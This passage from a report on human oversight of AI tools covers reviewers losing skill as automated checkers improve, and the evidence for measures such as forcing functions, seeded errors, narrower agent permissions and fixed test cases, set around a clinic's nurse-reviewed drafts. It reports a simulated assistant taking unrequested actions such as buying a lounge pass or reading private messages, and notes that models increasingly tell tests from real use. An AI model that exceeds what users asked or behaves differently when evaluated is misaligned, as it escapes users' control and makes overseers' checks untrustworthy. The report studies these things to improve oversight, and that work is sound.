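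Other trials also suggest that the effect depends on what people ask for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the scores of 211 people on a later test taken without it. The average gain would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile, and most of it remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

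The Trio quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned in an hour. Someone who delegates the first task may still learn the library over the following months by repairing the code when it breaks. But they may instead ask the assistant to repair it, as four participants did, and those four had the lowest scores.

### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

The problem depends on employers as well as individual habits, because employers decide how much practice and training to pay for. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and automated checker look for the same kind of error. The checker sometimes stops working, and the staff must then find the errors alone. Their ability to do so, called *verification capacity*, falls by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces what is lost. The organisation knows this when it sets its budget.

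In the model, evidence from different sources adds up. Let *B* be what untrained people can see, *S* what trained skill adds and *C* what the checker adds. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, they detect this share of the errors:

Φ(√(B + S + C) − 1.645)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. Gan and Gan set *B* at 0.25, so untrained people with no checker would catch about 13% of errors. They then calculated how much skill the organisation would keep with each of three checkers if it minimised the total cost of errors, practice and training.

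| Checker (*C*) | Skill kept (*S*) | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle (6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best (16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

By the formula, cutting skill from 5.12 to 0.48 would lower detection on an ordinary day from 86.8% to about 53% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.9% to 99.3% with the best. Since the best checker leaves practice adding less than one percentage point to detection, the organisation stops paying for routine practice and keeps only a little training. It starts to rebuild skill as soon as the checker fails, but in the meantime it misses nearly four errors in five.

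The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so complacency does not explain the loss. It still does better overall with the best checker. Over a long period in which the checker is down a fifth of the time, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During the interruptions alone, it does worse with the best checker, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. If the organisation bears only part of the harm, it keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails if it bears 30% of the harm, compared with 50% if it bears all of it.

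The model does not support buying a worse checker. If a regulator required the organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors at any time without its checker, costs would rise by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. They would still be about a third lower than for the organisation with the middle checker.

Retraining staff after a checker fails cannot replace the skill they already have, because training takes time to help. In the table, training helps from the next period. If it took four periods instead, and staff lost 10% of their skill in each, they would need 37% more skill than the standard requires when the checker failed (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37) to keep meeting it until the training took effect.

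### What the model assumes

Gan and Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. Commercial tools may fail far less often than a fifth of the time, and an organisation that expects fewer failures has even less reason to keep its skills. No one knows how quickly reviewers of AI output lose skill.

The result also depends on the checker replacing what experts contribute. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable. A scan that shows finer detail, for example, may be useful only to someone who can interpret it, which would give a hospital that bought the scanner more reason to train its staff. In the model, a better checker always reduces the value of skill if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound work. Under a stricter limit, a better checker may increase the value of skill when detection is low, but not if it can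 find at least half of the errors without trained staff.

In the model, errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. In practice, a single software change might both disable the checker and introduce new faults, so staff would face the most errors when they were least able to find them.

The model behind the table also assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed. The clinic did not know that its vendor had replaced the AI model, so it would have had no reason to start retraining anyone. The table also leaves out the effect of deference. Reviewers who trust the checker too much would do worse than the table suggests even while the checker works, and they would be slower to suspect that it had stopped working properly.

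### What regulators require of pilots and reactor operators

Aviation and nuclear regulators faced this problem long before language models, and some require a minimum amount of recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules, under which an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

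Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent hand-flying practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so practice may not explain the whole difference in performance.

But a count of landings or shifts doesn't show what someone can do. A reactor operator could work seven quiet shifts without diagnosing a fault. The nuclear rules therefore also require an operating test every year and annual practice of specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. The landing rule has a similar gap, because three landings may mostly exercise manual control. Airline pilots who rely on automation keep that skill better than the thinking that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is without the computer's help.

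Even the amount of practice can be hard to measure. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots did so and had no process to ensure they stayed proficient. Office work may be even harder to monitor. In an early trial run of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second trial run, after a stricter warning, about 25% did.

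If the clinic required each nurse to write ten replies a week without the tool, a nurse could meet the requirement by answering ten questions about parking, which would give her no practice at noticing a dangerous combination of drugs. To find out whether the rule was working, the clinic would have to test which errors nurses can find without the tool.

### When a lost skill no longer matters

Many people would answer that skills have always disappeared when tools made them unnecessary, and that few of them are missed. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily fix syntax mistakes by searching or asking an AI, and they expect syntax details to matter less as coding tools spread.

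The same could be true of colonoscopy if AI is always available and patients do better with it, since they would then have little reason to care how their doctors perform without it. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. In the Polish data, however, detection with AI was no higher than the earlier rate without it.

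The reply holds only if the organisation has some other protection when the tool fails. Gan and Gan note that staff may need little or no skill in reserve if a second, independent checker can take over, or if the work can safely wait. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the AI is working again, but a pilot can't postpone a landing for long. Reviewers can also compensate for lost skill by flagging more work as suspicious, though someone then has to look at the extra cases. If the staff with the best checker in the table accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, rather than 21.5%.

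Losing a skill is safe only if people also don't need it to judge the tool's output while the tool appears to be working. A programmer who has forgotten a command's syntax will usually get an error message, but if she has forgotten how to reason about faults, a silent defect in AI-written code will look fine to her. Similarly, the clinic's nurses could forget how to word an appointment reminder without putting anyone at risk. They can't safely forget which medicines are dangerous with a blood thinner, because nothing in a bad draft would show them that they need to know.

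## Which measures make people check again

Even a nurse who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with a blood thinner will stop a bad draft only if she opens the patient's record. Telling her to open it may not be enough, since telling the students in Skitka's study to verify made no reliable difference. Researchers and employers have therefore tried to change the work itself. Some measures slow reviewers down, make checking easier or give them more errors to find. Others allow for missed errors by limiting what the tool can do or counting the errors that get past reviewers.

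### Deciding before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgement to make the person think. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before language models. For example, a doctor may have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. An interface can delay the advice, show it only when the user asks, or make the user commit to an answer before seeing it.

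Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people liked the forcing designs less. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. This matters to employers because staff work around controls that annoy them.

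The benefit went disproportionately to people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning they enjoy thinking hard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions all failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition, so such measures may be least effective for the reviewers who most need them.

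*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that studies of over-reliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a right answer. Choosing one of four options takes a moment, but a nurse can only commit to a reply to a patient by writing it, and then she no longer needs the draft. The clinic could ask for something smaller, such as a note of the one fact the reply must get right. At 20 seconds each, 50 notes a week would take about 17 minutes. But a nurse in a hurry could type a full stop instead of a note, and experiments built on single decisions can't show how soon she would start doing that.

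### Giving a reason in writing

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a forcing function in a writing task. Students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to it. Four were deliberately bad. One cited a made-up theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted the possible results, and one suggested a structure unsuited to a proposal. In the main comparison of 129 students, about half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the others also had to write a brief reason each time.

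Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only clicked. They did not accept fewer of the sound suggestions (86% with reasons and 81% without). Requiring reasons made students more selective, whereas the sceptical annotators in the emissions experiment had also rejected more correct figures.

Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement as their reason, such as "it's reasonable". Others repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. Some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary", which didn't show that they had seen what was wrong with it. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 20 of the 65 who only clicked. That difference could be due to chance. The experiment can't establish why the requirement worked, but having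 to type may simply have slowed students down enough to read.

Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they didn't. The students did this only once, and half of the suggestions were bad. A nurse who had to justify her decisions on 50 mostly sound drafts a week might soon settle on a stock phrase.

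Trials with practising doctors are more realistic in this respect, though they did not involve AI. Doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections saw a summary of the guidelines and a request to justify the prescription. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* explains that the justification went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If a doctor left it blank, the record would state that she had given no justification. She did not have to write anything if she cancelled the order.

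The method had no significant effect in the pilot trial. In a larger trial, it cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

The prompt required a reason only for the choice its designers wanted to discourage. A review screen that asks the nurse for a reason only when she changes a draft would discourage changes, because approving would be easier. The clinic should instead ask for her reasons when she approves a risky draft, such as one about medicines, and let colleagues see them.

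### Explanations that make a check cheaper

*AI Watchdog* notes that explanations can make people accept an AI tool's recommendations more often, even wrong ones. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound more plausible. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments explained its wrong answers briefly and confidently, and most people who opened it followed those answers.

Explanations help when they make checking easier than doing the task alone, as the highlighted routes did in the largest mazes. *AI Watchdog* describes another experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation. Complete solutions reduced this reliance further, possibly because the partial ones sometimes left out the part with the error. In data analysis, users could verify an AI's work more easily when the software split it into steps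 and assumptions they could edit.

Suppose the clinic's tool drafts a message telling a patient that she may take ibuprofen. If the tool adds only that short courses are safe for most adults, the nurse has nothing to check the draft against. If the screen shows the patient's medication list next to the sentence about ibuprofen, the nurse can see within seconds that the patient takes a blood thinner. The software has to show the whole list, because a list filtered by the model may omit the same drug that the draft failed to take into account.

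The list would take the nurse almost no time, but it would not reveal a question missing from the draft. She may also stop paying attention to a list that appears on every screen, just as people in the flight simulator monitored gauges poorly even when the gauges were in the middle of the display.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports add errors for their staff to find. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that American checkpoints would soon use software that showed screeners fictional weapons, to make them more diligent and to record their responses. Many airports now use this method, called *threat image projection*.

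*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The software also records the fake threats that screeners miss.

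The fake threats are supposed to counter the low-prevalence effect by giving screeners more to find, and to give them feedback they rarely get from real bags. It is less clear how well they keep screeners attentive. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more of the fake threats after ten minutes. The method therefore reveals lapses but doesn't prevent them. The programmers stayed alert only briefly after a visible failure, which suggests that an employer would have to keep seeding errors.

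Showing screeners fake threats has better support as a way to measure detection. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of these. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. However, screeners caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of the fakes would not necessarily catch 90% of real threats.

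Scores on the fake threats also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Some images also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report that about one in six has a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In their experiment with 83 screeners, badly aligned threats were easier to find. But they estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

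### Twenty seeded errors at the clinic

Suppose the clinic seeds 20 wrong drafts and the nurses catch 12. The catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be quite different because the sample is small. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With a catch rate *p* of 0.6, a sample *n* of 20 and *z* equal to 1.96, the interval runs from 39% to 78%.

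This interval can be enough for a decision. If the tool makes a dangerous error in one draft in 200, and the clinic will tolerate one dangerous reply in 1,000, its nurses must catch at least 80% of the dangerous errors. The interval's upper end is just below that, although a more cautious formula puts it at 81%. The clinic has good reason to doubt that its review catches enough errors, even though it can't tell whether the nurses catch most of them or fewer than half.

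Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors reached patients. If the nurses found six real errors in the same period, and they catch real errors as often as seeded ones, there were about ten in all and about four reached patients. Given the interval for the catch rate, that last number could be from about two to ten.

Twenty seeded errors are too few to measure change reliably. If the nurses caught 16 of the next 20, the improvement could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take roughly 90 seeded errors. A clinic with 50 drafts a week would need more than a year to seed that many at the airport's rate of 2.9% of items. If it seeded them faster, the nurses would see errors more often and probably check more carefully. The clinic would benefit while the seeding lasted, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply once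 it stopped.

Nurses may object that their employer is setting traps for them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold. Buser and colleagues examined whether such scores are fair by measuring their *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. They found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, but they advise at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

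If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Cutting the test from 100 items to 20 makes *k* 0.2, so reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. If nurses resemble screeners, about two thirds of the variation between their scores would be due to chance, even if each nurse received 20 seeded errors. Penalties based on those scores would often punish nurses for bad luck and give them a reason to warn each other about seeded drafts. The clinic would do better to announce the seeding in advance, use only the group's result and show each nurse privately what she missed.

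The safety objection is more serious because a seeded draft could reach a patient, whereas a fake bomb disappears from the screen. After the nurse pressed send, the software would have to stop the message at the last step before it reached the patient, explain the error and replace the draft with a correct one. Otherwise, a nurse who filed a seeded draft as a reminder would bypass the review screen and send the patient the wrong dose that the clinic had planted.

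*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing message tools in an isolated environment, where mistakes can't endanger patients. Testers could safely plant errors there, but nurses who know they are in a test may read more carefully than they do when the waiting room is full.

### Permissions with narrower limits

Organisations that use AI agents can also rely less on users' attention. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) studied 16 people who used agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. That option often covers a whole tool, so a user who chooses it for a search of her sales folder may also let the agent search her tax returns.

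Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that offers narrower choices. When the agent first asks to search the sales folder, the user can let it search one file, that folder or a wider area. Later searches within that limit go ahead without a prompt, and a search outside it brings up a new one. The limits also cover where the data goes, how sensitive it is, and whether the agent is reading, changing or deleting something.

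Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They granted a lasting permission with limits in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and a blanket permission in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. These figures show that people will use narrower permissions, but they don't measure how much harm those permissions prevent. The study was small, and the people who ran it had built ConLeash.

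Li and colleagues then replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a limit, Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, and "Always Allow" stopped none. But they used ConLeash's own definition of a limit, while auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. When ConLeash flags an action, it usually just shows the user another prompt, which she may dismiss like the others. It also adds a delay, since a language model takes 4.7 seconds to interpret each action.

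In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people could settle such decisions in advance. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only on those that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

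The people with rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group without rules, who decided everything themselves. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. When prompted about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

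Yan concludes that people expressed a preference without committing to a decision. They may also have felt that their rules had already dealt with the worst risks, which would make them less careful at the prompt. The result is somewhat uncertain because Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising, and nobody's own money or messages were at stake. Some people may also have thought the lounge pass was a good idea. Even so, the rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 without leading to better decisions.

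A firm ban works even when the user is not paying attention. Participants in the ConLeash study wrote 48 bans in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to others, and the program enforced 45 of them. It could not interpret the other three, which included "don't touch my photos". Bans also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that users of five commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer with little transparency, so few commercial products seem to offer a good middle course.

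### Figures that still mean something in the sixth month

The clinic also has to find out whether its measures keep working. The EU's oversight duties set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and the figures that software collects automatically can mislead. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that researchers commonly track the length of AI-drafted replies and the *edit distance*, which is how much the sent message differs from the draft. Edit distance can fall because the drafts got better or because nurses stopped reading them.

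Suppose the clinic's first model makes errors in 2% of drafts and the nurses correct 90% of those drafts. In every 100 drafts, they correct 1.8, and 0.2 go out with an error. Six months later, a new model makes errors in 6% of drafts and the nurses correct only 20% of them. They now correct 1.2 drafts in every 100, and 4.8 go out with an error, 24 times as many as before. Yet the tool appears to have improved, because approvals have risen and corrections have fallen.

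A high edit rate would not prove that review works either. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues did not adequately address the errors. That is more than left the faulty drafts unedited, so some physicians must have edited a draft without adequately addressing its error. Edited replies can also keep the model's assessment of a case. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a study in which edited replies were closer to GPT-4's drafts than to replies physicians wrote themselves.

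Satisfaction scores are no better. Of the 20 physicians, 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, and most thought they were safe. Scores can also fall because users' standards rise, even when the tool hasn't changed.

Fixed test cases measure the tool without relying on the nurses. The clinic could write 40 messages, list what a good reply to each must contain, and run them through the tool every week. If the drafts no longer included a question about how long a cough had lasted, the clinic would find out even if no nurse had noticed. Some messages should be difficult, because a rise in errors from 2% to 6% would add fewer than two failures among 40 ordinary messages. All of them should look like real messages, since Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use.

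The clinic needs a second nurse to estimate how many errors the first one misses. The second nurse would compare a random sample of the original drafts with the records, without seeing what the first had changed. Suppose the first nurse found 12 errors in the sample and the second found 10, including 8 that the first had also found. The second nurse then found 8 of the first nurse's 12 errors, or two thirds. If she found the same share of all the errors, there were 15. The nurses found 14 between them, so both missed about one. By this estimate, the first nurse caught 12 of the 15 errors, or 80%.

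This estimate will be too favourable if both nurses tend to overlook the same things, such as questions missing from a draft. It would also take about six months for the sample to include 15 errors, if ten drafts a week were read a second time and the error rate was 6%. At four minutes a draft, the second readings would take 40 minutes a week.

The clinic can use notices of model changes to decide when to check more drafts. If the vendor announced a new model, the nurses could check all 50 drafts a week for the next fortnight. The vendor should say which kinds of reply may have changed, so that nurses know where to look. If it sends a notice every week without saying what changed, staff will probably treat it like any other alert.

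### How strong the evidence is

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Accepting advice without thinking | Moderate for single decisions, but three designs failed in psychiatric risk judgements |
| Written reasons | Approving out of habit | Moderate: one classroom experiment with AI, and mixed results from two antibiotic trials |
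| Explanations | Checks that take too much effort | Moderate when they make checking easier; otherwise they can increase over-reliance |
| Seeded errors | Rare errors and an unknown catch rate | Good for measuring detection at airports, weak for keeping attention up |
| Permissions with narrower limits | Blanket approval of an agent's actions | Weak: 16 users, with no measure of harm prevented |
| Permission rules written by users | Too many prompts | One experiment, in which protection got worse |
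| Fixed test cases | Unnoticed changes in the tool | Sound reasoning, but no trial in a workplace like the clinic |
| Independent second readings | Errors that the first reviewer misses | Sound reasoning, but no trial in a workplace like the clinic |
| Notices of model changes | Trust based on an older model | Weak: useful only if staff respond by checking more |
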